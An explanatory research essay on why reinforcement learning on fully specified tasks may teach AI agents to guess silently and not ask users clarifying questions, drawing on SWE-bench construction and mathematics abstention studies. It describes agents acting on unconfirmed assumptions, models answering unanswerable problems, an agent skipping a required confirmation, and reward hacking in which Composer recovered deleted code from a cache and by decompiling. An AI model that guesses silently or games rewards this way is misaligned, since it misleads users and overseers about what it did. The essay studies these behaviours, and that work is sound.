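# Why training on fully specified tasks may teach AI agents never to consult their users

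## When a question to the user is worth asking

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor, a web browser or a company's database, to carry out a task for a person over many steps. People instruct these agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out. For example, a shop owner who tells an agent to "take the inactive customers off the mailing list" may mean customers who have bought nothing for a year or customers who have opened none of the shop's emails in that time. Both readings are sensible, but they pick out different people, and the shop's files don't show which one the owner means. The agent can ask the owner, or it can remove customers according to the likelier reading.

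One explanation for why agents start deleting without asking is that developers train them mostly on fully specified tasks, whose instructions and environment contain all the information needed to do them correctly. Asking the user never helps on such tasks, so agents learn not to ask. According to this explanation, the habit then carries over to underspecified tasks, which lack information that the user could supply. There it does harm, because the agent fills the gap with an assumption and does not tell the user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a study of tool-using agents trained with simulated users, reports agents that act without confirmation after training, and warns of harm to people who describe their needs incompletely, often those with the least technical experience.

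The weak point of the argument is the assumption that a habit of not asking, learned on fully specified tasks, carries over to incomplete ones. A model might instead learn to ask only when a task is incomplete, as a competent employee does.

Agents rarely ask their users questions unprompted. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated people with different habits. On its information tasks, where most of the omitted requirements fall, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. On tasks that called for an action, agents asked in 78% of the cases in which the user wanted to review first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% of those in which the user told the agent to act. So the agents can ask, and how often they do depends heavily on the instruction. These results don't explain why they so rarely ask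 unprompted.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt with a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model doesn't have to want reward for this to work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer. Supervised fine-tuning, which often comes first, trains the model to imitate example responses. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the instructions and tools, including any tool for reaching the user. During training, the user is usually simulated by a second language model, which has the missing information and answers in place of a person.

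### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's likeliest reading is right. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, and let c be the cost of a question, in the same units, to the person who has to answer it. Assume for now that the answer settles the matter. Acting at once earns p on average. Asking first earns 1 − c. The agent should therefore ask when

1 − p > c.

If the agent gives the "bought nothing" reading a probability p of 0.7 and the penalty for asking a question is 0.1, acting earns 0.7 and asking earns 0.9, so the agent should ask. If the owner had written "customers who have bought nothing for a year", p would be 1, so acting would earn 1 and asking would still earn 0.9. Asking would be worse than acting even with a smaller penalty, because 1 − p, the gain from asking before the penalty, would be zero.

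The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for agents. The agent holds a belief, which is a probability for each thing the user might want, and calculates the expected worth of its best action under that belief. For each possible question, it then considers the possible answers, updates the belief on each one, finds the best action again, and averages the results. The value of the question is this average minus the original expected worth, and the agent asks only if that value exceeds c. With two readings, the best action is worth p before the answer and 1 after it, so the value of the question is 1 − p, as in the rule. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) covers the limiting case, where the information in an answer has no positive value because it changes neither the agent's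 belief, nor its authorisation, nor the worth of any later action.

Questions to the user are useless on a fully specified task only if the agent can find and understand what the instructions contain. An agent that has misread complete instructions may be quite unsure, and an answer from the user would help it. Models asked a total of 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, and 53% of them concerned a requirement the user had already stated. Rereading the instructions would have taken less effort than asking.

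Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the stakes. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues mixed two guessing games. Naming the right animal was worth 1, and naming the right medical diagnosis was worth 10. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, an agent that is 95% sure should not ask about the animal, because the answer is worth only 0.05, but it should ask about the diagnosis, where the answer is worth 0.5. A fixed threshold, such as asking when less than 90% sure, cannot handle both games. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their value-of-information agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best-tuned threshold.

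If a question has only a probability h of targeting the information the agent is missing, it is worth h(1 − p). Question precision is the share of an agent's questions that target missing information, and gap recall is the share of the missing pieces that its questions recover. Precision in *PersonaCUABench* was 24%. As a rough illustration, at that precision a question in the mailing-list example, where the agent's guess is wrong three times in ten, would be worth 0.24 × 0.3, or 0.072. That is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking, so the agent would do better to guess.

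The last complication is that users can correct the agent afterwards. Suppose the owner sees the wrong result and fixes it, which reduces the value of the outcome by k. Acting now then has an expected value of 1 − (1 − p)k, and asking is better only when (1 − p)k > c. If the agent is drafting a list for the owner to review, k might be 0.2, and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 is too small to justify a question, so the agent should go ahead. If the deletion is permanent, k is 1 and the original rule applies. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a language model proposes several possible intents, weighs them, and simulates the user's answers and corrections before choosing whether to ask. On a household planning test, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A policy fine-tuned to ask clarifying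 questions reached 44% with roughly five times as many questions, and even an agent that always asked did about six points worse than the new method. In a question-answering test where users could correct the agent, the method often estimated that asking had no advantage over acting and being corrected.

An agent can err by guessing silently when a question would have been worth asking, or by over-asking, which means asking questions whose answers aren't worth the user's time. A low rate of asking therefore doesn't prove that an agent is at fault.

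### Assistance games

The rule assumes that the agent is trying to do what the user wants without fully knowing what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning θ, and designers do not have to add a bonus for asking questions. In the paper's example, a robot learning to make coffee might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for.

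Another of their examples shows how much such knowledge can be worth. The human wants office supplies; each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose it has no idea of θ and treats every value as equally likely. Its best choice is 50 of each, worth 50, since 90 of a single item would be worth only 45 on average. If it learned θ first, it would make 90 paperclips when θ is above 5/9, 90 staples when θ is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between, for an average of about 67.8. Learning θ is worth 17.8, and any question that revealed it for less would pay. (In the original example the robot learns by watching what the human makes, which reveals less than a straight answer would.)

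*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that, once the human's behavior is fixed, finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard problem of choosing actions step by step while part of the situation is hidden. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites the same work for a practical advantage: an assistant that learns while it acts can reduce the uncertainty that affects its decisions. For example, it has no reason to ask why the owner of a mailing list wants it shortened if every answer leads to the same deletions.

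For years researchers could solve only toy versions of these games. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled one up in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. Their algorithm predicts the hidden plan separately from choosing its moves. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning and 4.0 for a human expert. This is good evidence that training can produce useful behaviour when the goal is uncertain, but weaker evidence about clarifying questions, because the assistant never asks anything in words. It watches the person while it builds, and learns when they break a misplaced block.

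They do sketch a version for language models, in which the moves are chat messages and the assistant cannot see the task description. They expect such an assistant to have an incentive to ask. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the assistance game, in which the assistant sees only the human's actions.

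### A few incomplete tasks in the mix

In these terms, a fully specified task is an assistance game in which nothing is hidden from the agent. Real training collections probably contain some incomplete tasks by accident, and these might preserve the agent's habit of asking.

Let a share q of the training tasks be incomplete, and suppose the agent cannot tell which. If it always acts, it succeeds on every complete task and on a fraction p of the incomplete ones, for an average of 1 − q(1 − p). If it always asks, it earns 1 − c. Asking pays only if

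q(1 − p) > c.

With p = 0.7 and c = 0.1, asking is worthwhile only if more than a third of the tasks are incomplete. At q = 0.05, the left side is 0.015, far below 0.1, so the best policy is never to ask. In a workplace where half of all requests have a gap, that policy would earn 0.85, while always asking would earn 0.9.

This result depends on the assumption that the agent cannot tell which tasks are incomplete. At q = 0.05, an agent that recognised every incomplete task and asked only there would average 0.995 in training, against 0.985 for one that never asks. Imperfect recognition would also help. If the agent flags 80% of the incomplete tasks and 5% of the complete ones, about 46% of the flagged tasks are incomplete. That is above the one-third threshold, so asking about flagged tasks raises the average score. But training gives the agent little incentive to learn this, because even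 perfect recognition adds only 0.01 to the average score, and a training run can gain far more by making the agent better at the complete tasks.

### Three ways training could suppress questions

In deployment, c stands for a person's time, but in training the harness and the grader determine its value, and an agent can come to ask less often for quite different reasons.

The most extreme case is a harness in which a question ends the attempt. Nobody answers, the grader checks the unfinished work, and the score is zero. In the rule, c is then 1, and asking is never worthwhile, however uncertain the agent is. Even with ten equally likely readings of the task, guessing earns 0.1 on average, which is more than the zero for asking.

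*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument about this kind of grading. It calls a grader binary if every response scores either 1 or 0 and abstaining always scores 0. Abstaining includes saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to give a definite answer. The paper proves that under such a grader, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer, because abstaining is certain to score 0 while some other response has a chance of scoring 1. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined used binary grading, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's change to a program passes unit tests.

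*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made many fewer errors by abstaining. The paper proposes stating in the question that abstaining earns some credit t, so that guessing gives a higher expected score only when the model is more than t likely to be right. A clarifying question can be scored the same way. If asking deducts c from the score and the user's answer settles the matter, asking is equivalent to an abstention that earns 1 − c, so a deduction of 0.1 corresponds to t = 0.9.

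The argument needs some work before it applies to underspecified tasks. Kalai and colleagues set aside what they call latent context, as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. They define an error using only the prompt and the response, so that answer cannot count as wrong. They also write mainly about the benchmarks developers use to compare and choose models, which put looser pressure on a model than a reward applied at every training step. When the same pass-or-fail check supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the pressure is direct. A model that starts out asking fairly often should then quickly lose the habit, even on tasks where it is very unsure. A harness that answers questions and lets the work continue should remove the effect.

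A milder harness does answer questions, but each one uses up steps or incurs an explicit penalty. *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) trained a question-answering "student" with +1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a penalty for asking that represented the patience of its "teacher". Because a wrong answer now loses a point as well as failing to gain one, asking increases the expected reward when 2(1 − p) > c. With such a penalty, asking should decline gradually and persist longest where the agent is least sure. A higher penalty should make the agent ask less, while too low a penalty, or a bonus for questions, would make it ask too often. If every training task is complete, even a tiny penalty favours not asking, but only weakly. With no penalty at all, a question on a complete task doesn't change the reward, so its lack of benefit alone wouldn't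 lead training to remove it.

The agent may also ask questions too rarely for training to affect how it asks. Reinforcement learning can directly reward or penalise only what occurs in the attempts. Many current methods have the model attempt the same task several times and compare the scores within that group. If 1% of attempts contain a question, a group of eight has a 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%, chance of containing at least one. The other 92% of groups provide no information about asking. If 5% of tasks are incomplete and the agent asks equally often on all tasks, only about one group in 260 contains a question on a task with a gap. At a precision of 24%, about one in a thousand would contain a question aimed at the gap.

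This creates no direct pressure against asking. A model that asked in 1% of attempts before training should still ask in roughly 1% afterwards, unless other changes to its behaviour shift the rate. The rate should therefore stay low, then improve quickly once somebody demonstrates good questions or rewards them often enough for the model to learn. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) takes a similar view of agents' judgment about when to seek help, calling it "undertrained rather than untrainable", and reports that rewarding well-aimed questions improved that judgment on tasks held out from training.

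In the Minecraft experiments, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to early training, when most of the blocks the assistant placed or broke were mistakes and lost reward, so it stopped building before it could learn to build well. If training penalizes each question, an agent could likewise stop asking before it learns to ask useful ones.

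To tell these mechanisms apart, researchers need to test the same model on the same incomplete requests before and after training. They also need to keep the amount of reasoning fixed, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort rose, even without further training.

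## SWE-bench and the making of fully specified tasks

The argument that training on complete tasks suppresses questions applies only if the tasks agents train on are complete. Coding is the best place to check this, because several groups have published how they build coding tasks for agents, and many follow the procedure of one test, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *SWE-bench* turned programmers' repairs to real software into tasks that a script can grade.

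### From GitHub issue to graded task

On GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, an issue is a post that reports a bug or requests a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code with and without the rest of the change, and kept a task only if at least one test failed without it and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks.

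The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines. It doesn't see the tests. It submits a patch, which is a file listing the lines to change, and a script applies the patch and runs the tests. The model has solved the task if all the tests pass, including tests of features that the repair shouldn't have changed.

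None of these steps compares the issue with the tests. A programmer wrote the tests to check one particular repair, often after discussing it with the maintainers, and the issue is usually older than that discussion. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test passes only if the function now warns that the setting is going away, using the exact words and version numbers that the maintainers settled on in the pull request. A programmer on the project could have joined that discussion, but the model has no access to it.

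### Discarding tasks and adding requirements

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague to be a fair test and whether the hidden tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 on either point. By that standard, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. These and other faults removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI chose 500 tasks from the remainder. The best score for its model GPT-4o was 33.2% on those tasks, up from 16% on the original test. OpenAI called the filter probably overzealous because a single strict developer could remove a task, so 38.3% is better read as a high estimate.

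For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) repaired task descriptions as well as checking them. They observe that fixing an issue typically takes long exchanges among users, contributors and maintainers. For each of 1,865 tasks, people gathered the surviving records of those exchanges and used them to write a problem statement and a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. Where the tests call new functions, they added an interface giving the functions' names and inputs. In effect, the model starts work with answers to questions that a developer might have asked.

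One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. The original request is to fetch book data from Google Books when Amazon has none. The added requirements name the file and the list in which the new source must appear. They also require the program to use Google Books only if two particular settings in the web request are on, and to log a warning if Google Books returns more than one match. Someone working from the original request alone would have had good reason to ask about the settings.

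OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the additions and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions, so it is a poor measure of how often the models misjudged what a user would want. They acknowledge that real software tasks can be underspecified and call the version without requirements potentially interesting. Other researchers have since built tests by removing information from these tasks.

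A hidden test is unfair if the instructions don't determine what it checks. If an issue permits two readings and the tests accept only one, two equally capable agents can submit equally sensible patches and one will pass while the other fails, so the score partly measures luck. A designer can discard the task, add the missing requirement, rewrite the tests to accept both readings, or provide somebody to answer the agent's questions. Rewriting the tests is hard because they have to call functions by name, and providing somebody to ask would mean testing communication as well as programming. Discarding the task or adding the requirement is therefore a sensible choice for a test of programming skill.

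Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified are still underspecified. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 26 of the 138 (18.8%), the tests checked functions that the description never mentioned. For example, one repair to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three while the description covered only one. These 26 tasks are about 5% of the whole set, too few to make asking on every task worthwhile at a penalty of 0.1 per question.

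Models sometimes filled these gaps from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly call for, and the model supplied it in its reasoning from memory of the release notes for Django, a web framework. Such memory helps with well-known public software, but not with how a shop owner privately defines an inactive customer.

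SWE-bench Pro had similar problems. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, some because the hidden tests enforced requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space but whose hidden test required two.

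### Training tasks built the same way

Developers build training tasks with the tools used to build these tests. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran SWE-bench's own extraction script on other Python projects and produced 2,438 training tasks with working tests. The main harness gave the agent a command line and a file editor. The researchers had two stronger models attempt the tasks, kept 491 runs that passed the tests, and trained a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

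SWE-Gym doesn't quite fit the premise that training tasks are fully specified, because many of its issues are probably incomplete, as in the original SWE-bench. Pan and colleagues checked that the tests ran and that the original repair passed them, but they excluded badly described problems only from a subset of 230 easier tasks. The agent still had no user who could fill the gaps, and a run entered the training data only if its code passed the tests. When a run on an incomplete task passed, the model had found the missing detail in the code, remembered it or guessed it.

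Newer collections screen the descriptions too. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) assembled 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Three language models rated every issue with a rubric adapted from SWE-bench Verified, and a task stayed only if all three rated its description adequate. The collection also has about 120,000 tasks based on pull requests with no linked issue. A language model wrote the problem descriptions for these after reading the pull request and the finished code. A writer who has the solution can include whatever the tests need, which people making requests can seldom do.

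The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is the most detailed public account. It describes how the company Reflection trained Beam, a model with publicly downloadable weights. Reflection started with several million tasks for reinforcement learning and kept nearly one million. It wanted tasks with "zero noise in their rewards", and its first example of a fault is missing instructions or context. Its candidate coding tasks included SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench V2. Language models reviewed each description, and then an agent called the ambiguity judge looked for tasks where the instructions allowed several reasonable solutions but the tests accepted only some. Where practical, this agent wrote such a solution and ran it to confirm that the tests rejected it. Reflection discarded the tasks that failed these checks.

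A fully specified task can have short instructions. For its command-line tasks, Reflection deliberately varied how much the instructions spelled out. The short instructions for one task are to merge two branches of a code project and preserve both sets of changes, while the long version adds rules about deleting files, rewriting history and installing packages. The short instructions omit only what an agent could easily infer from the context, the files or common sense. This training includes terse requests, but the right response to them is always to look around for what is missing. An agent could therefore learn to search the files for every missing detail, including a preference that only the user knows.

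Developers can also create fully specified tasks without starting from a GitHub issue. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes feature deletion, a method the company used to train the model in its AI code editor. An agent receives a working program with a large set of tests and deletes the code for one feature, leaving the rest of the program usable. The model in training then has to rewrite the feature, and its reward depends on the tests. Because the feature already existed, whoever writes the instructions can fully describe its correct behaviour. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version, but does not say how many were feature deletions.

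Reflection used the same method for Beam. It wrote the instructions as a specification of the removed behaviour, designed the tests to accept alternative implementations, and checked that the tests failed without the feature and passed once the original code was restored.

In one feature-deletion task, Composer found a leftover cache from a type checker, worked out its file format and recovered the name and inputs of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor treats both as reward hacking, meaning the model earned the reward without doing the intended work. This kind of training teaches a model to look for missing information in the environment, and these are also extreme cases of that behavior.

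### Why a lucky guess scores as well as an answer

Suppose agents are told to write a program that returns "a default value" when it can't read a file, and the hidden tests accept only an empty list. One agent assumes an empty list. A second asks the user, learns that an empty list is wanted, and writes the same code. A third assumes zero. The first two score 1 and the third scores 0. *HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) criticises SWE-bench and similar tests because their scores can't distinguish an agent that guessed correctly from one that checked with the user.

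The tests also check only the code, not the agent's closing message, so an agent that guesses gains nothing by adding "I assumed an empty list; tell me if that's wrong". That sentence could let a real user quickly correct a wrong guess that might otherwise surface as a fault months later.

In reinforcement learning, the two successful agents would receive equal credit for being correct. But Beam's training, for example, also included a length penalty that favoured the shorter of two equally correct solutions, and a run that includes a question will often be longer. In this example, though, the model mostly learns what to guess. Training makes "empty list" more likely and "zero" less likely, so the model gets better at predicting what programmers conventionally want. This skill is useful and makes asking less useful on ordinary software tasks, but it doesn't help with a user whose wishes are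 unconventional.

Filtering by difficulty strengthens the effect. Reflection discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed to solve within a fixed number of attempts. Suppose a task omits a detail with n equally likely values, and each of k attempts picks one at random but does everything else correctly. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k. With eight attempts, a task with two possible values passes the filter 99.6% of the time, one with ten values 57%, and one with a thousand values 0.8%. The incomplete tasks that remain are therefore mostly those where guessing works fairly well. In practice, a model's attempts vary less because it tends to repeat its favourite guess, but this also favours tasks where the missing detail is the obvious one.

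### Training data with users in it

Some agent training includes users, although coding tasks can give the opposite impression. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) objected that existing tests gave agents all the information at the start. In their test, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer, following an instruction the agent can't see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves her the most money. The agent can look up and change orders, but it has to learn what she wants by talking to her.

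When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained any figures the customer needed. This grading also requires complete instructions, but here the customer holds them. If the hidden instruction didn't mention a payment method, the simulated customer might choose differently each time, and the correct final state would change. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each instruction with an agent and revised it until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. They ran every shop task more than 40 times to find the faulty ones.

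An agent trained on such tasks would have a reason to ask questions, because the tasks are underspecified from its point of view and asking is often the only way to finish them. But the simulated customer always has a definite answer, whereas a real customer may not have thought about the question. The reward also shares a weakness with the coding tests. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can still score 1 if it returns an item without getting the confirmation the shop's rules require.

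τ-bench has only 165 tasks and its purpose is testing, but researchers now train agents in settings derived from it. *Not Every User Says It All* trained two small models on the shop tasks of its successor, τ²-bench, and varied how much the simulated user left out. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained agents with simulated users in five environments and tested them in those and three others. The best training method raised the average score from 19.4 to 32.4 when GPT-5.6 played the user, and from 16.1 to 29.8 when Claude Opus 5 did. These averages cover persuasion and guessing games as well as service tasks, so they don't isolate the effect on clarifying questions.

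Reflection trained with simulated users on a larger scale. Its tasks for general tool use gave agents access to business and consumer software, and 59% of them included a simulated user. Some of these users followed a script, and others disclosed details when asked. The conversations averaged about 13 turns. Reflection trained two models separately and then merged them: an "agentic teacher" for skills such as coding, mathematics and search, and an "alignment teacher" for qualities such as safety and helpfulness. Only the alignment teacher received the reinforcement learning on general tool use, so the training with users was largely separate from the training on skills such as coding. The training with users led the agent to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations, which Reflection noted with concern.

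It is harder to say how common such data are. In *Trajectory2Task*, a paper at the ACL conference on language technology, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) state that realistic conversations with missing information or changing goals are "under-represented in common training sets", but they give no count. They blame the cost of collecting such conversations and generate their own. One model carries out a series of actions in the simulated shop, then a second model writes a customer request that leads to them. In the ambiguous version, the simulated customer withholds an essential detail, such as an order number, until the agent asks for it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also had to create its examples, by deleting information from issues in SWE-Gym's larger raw collection. This gives some support to the claim that such data are under-represented, because researchers would have less need to make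 their own if ready-made data were plentiful.

The share of fully specified tasks in the strongest models' training data is not public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their training mixes, and Cursor describes its methods without giving proportions. Reflection lists its sources and filters but doesn't give the final weight of each kind of coding task. Anthropic has said that it trains Claude to ask for clarification, so it would be wrong to assume that the leading laboratories train only on complete tasks. Open coding datasets consist largely of tasks that are complete, or that are incomplete but give the agent nobody to ask. The leading laboratories' data may be similar, but this is inferred from shared methods and the need for rewards that a program can check.

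## Mathematics training in which every problem has an answer

Open coding datasets show what agents practise on, but not how that practice changes a model. Researchers have come closest to a before-and-after test in mathematics, where it is easy to collect thousands of problems with known answers and to make a problem unanswerable by deleting a number. These experiments measure abstention, usually as the share of unanswerable problems on which the model says "I don't know". They don't measure whether the model asks clarifying questions, because nobody is there to answer them.

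Abstaining is different from asking, which limits what we can learn about agents from these experiments. Both require a model to notice that something is missing. Abstaining then ends the task, whereas asking continues it and requires the model to work out which missing fact matters and put it into a question. A model could therefore stop abstaining but still ask, just as a good builder seldom turns down a job but often phones the client. If abstention falls after training, the model has probably become more willing to answer despite missing information, but this does not show that it would also fail to consult an available user. A user also could not help with some of the test questions, such as where all aliens are located.

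### Forty thousand solvable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran the most direct experiment. They took four small open models and trained them by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Two were base models, which predict text but have had no training in following instructions: Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already had such training. (The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

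The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 questions from contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Shi and colleagues set 300 aside and trained on the remaining 40,007, all of which had a known answer. To every problem they added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0.

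They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 school-level word problems from UMWP, 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, and 246 competition problems they had made unanswerable themselves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Abstention fell for every model on every test, in some cases by more than 80%. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and test, the trained model abstained at most 2% of the time.

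Even before this training, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave answers to 70% of word problems that had none. Reinforcement learning removed most of the model's already weak tendency to decline such problems, so the training can't be the only reason these models answer when they shouldn't.

In one of the spoiled problems, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. In the original, the numbers start at 1, so the answer is 7. Without that detail, there are many solutions. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers, did the algebra correctly, and answered 37. It guessed silently, like an agent that picks one of two meanings of "inactive customer". A user could have settled the question in a few words.

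Shi and colleagues counted a response as abstaining only if its final answer was exactly "I don't know". A model that asked a good question, such as whether the numbers started at 1, would have failed the test along with the one that answered 37.

### Why abstaining never beats guessing

The general argument that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing applies here in its simplest form. Suppose the model abstains on a problem with probability a, and when it does answer, it is right with probability p. Abstaining earns nothing, so its expected reward is

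(1 − a)p.

Expected reward is highest when the abstention rate, a, is zero. Each extra percentage point of abstention lowers it by p/100, where p is the probability that the model's answer is correct. The pressure to answer is therefore strongest on problems the model usually solves and disappears on those it never solves, where abstaining and guessing earn the same reward.

That explains why the models stopped abstaining on solvable problems, but not why they stopped on unanswerable ones, since the training contained none. A model that abstained only when information was missing would have scored exactly as well in training as one that never abstained. Yet the models moved towards never abstaining, on factual questions as well as mathematical ones. The argument about agents depends on this kind of carry-over from training to cases that the training left out.

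The drop on unanswerable problems may have a less worrying explanation. Before training, the models may have said "I don't know" to anything that looked hard, whether or not it had an answer. Training would rightly have removed that habit, and the models need not have lost any judgement about missing information. Figures for how often the untrained models abstained on solvable problems would help to separate the two explanations, but Shi and colleagues give only accuracy for those problems.

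### Replacing one problem in ten

For a second set of training runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and kept everything else the same. On the unanswerable problems, only "I don't know" received a reward of 1. OpenAI's model o3-mini wrote these versions. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, change the question to one about something the problem never mentions, remove the question, or leave the problem unaltered. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 87% of the alterations had worked.

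The table compares each model after training on solvable problems alone with the same model after training on the mixture. The first three columns show the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and the last two show its accuracy on solvable questions.

| Model | Word problems (UMWP) | Factual questions (SelfAware) | Spoiled competition problems | School mathematics (GSM8K), accuracy | 2023 competition (AMC), accuracy |
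|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

Three of the models went from almost never abstaining to abstaining most of the time. Both runs used the same algorithm and the same number of training steps, so whether reinforcement learning destroys abstention depends on which problems it uses and what it rewards.

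With 10% unanswerable problems, the smallest model barely recovered, averaging about 0.15 over the three tests. It rose to about 0.9 only when their share reached 30%. One likely reason is that it abstained too rarely for the reward to have much effect. Each training step covered 1,024 attempts, about 100 of them on unanswerable problems in the 10% mixture. A model that abstained on 1% of those would have produced roughly one rewarded abstention per step, against more than 900 attempts at problems where abstaining earned nothing. The speed of learning fits this account. The two instruction-tuned models, already trained to follow instructions such as "reply 'I don't know'", often reached their new level within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150.

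Training on a mixture with only 1% unanswerable problems made little difference to any of the models. This result is relevant to the incomplete tasks that end up in coding collections by accident. OpenAI found faulty descriptions in about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but no run tested a share between 1% and 10%.

Coding is also a harder case than the 10% result suggests. On a spoiled mathematics problem a guess always scores 0, so a model that recognises such problems gains a full point on each, or 0.1 on average when they make up a tenth of the training. On an incomplete coding task a guess often passes. With the earlier figures of a 70% chance of guessing right and a 0.1 penalty for asking, a model that recognised every incomplete task would gain 0.2 on each, or 0.02 on average, which makes the incentive to learn the distinction five times smaller.

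Accuracy on solvable problems fell slightly, in most cases by five percentage points or less. It fell by up to ten points on the competition test, but that test has only 40 problems, so a ten-point drop is four problems, averaged over eight runs.

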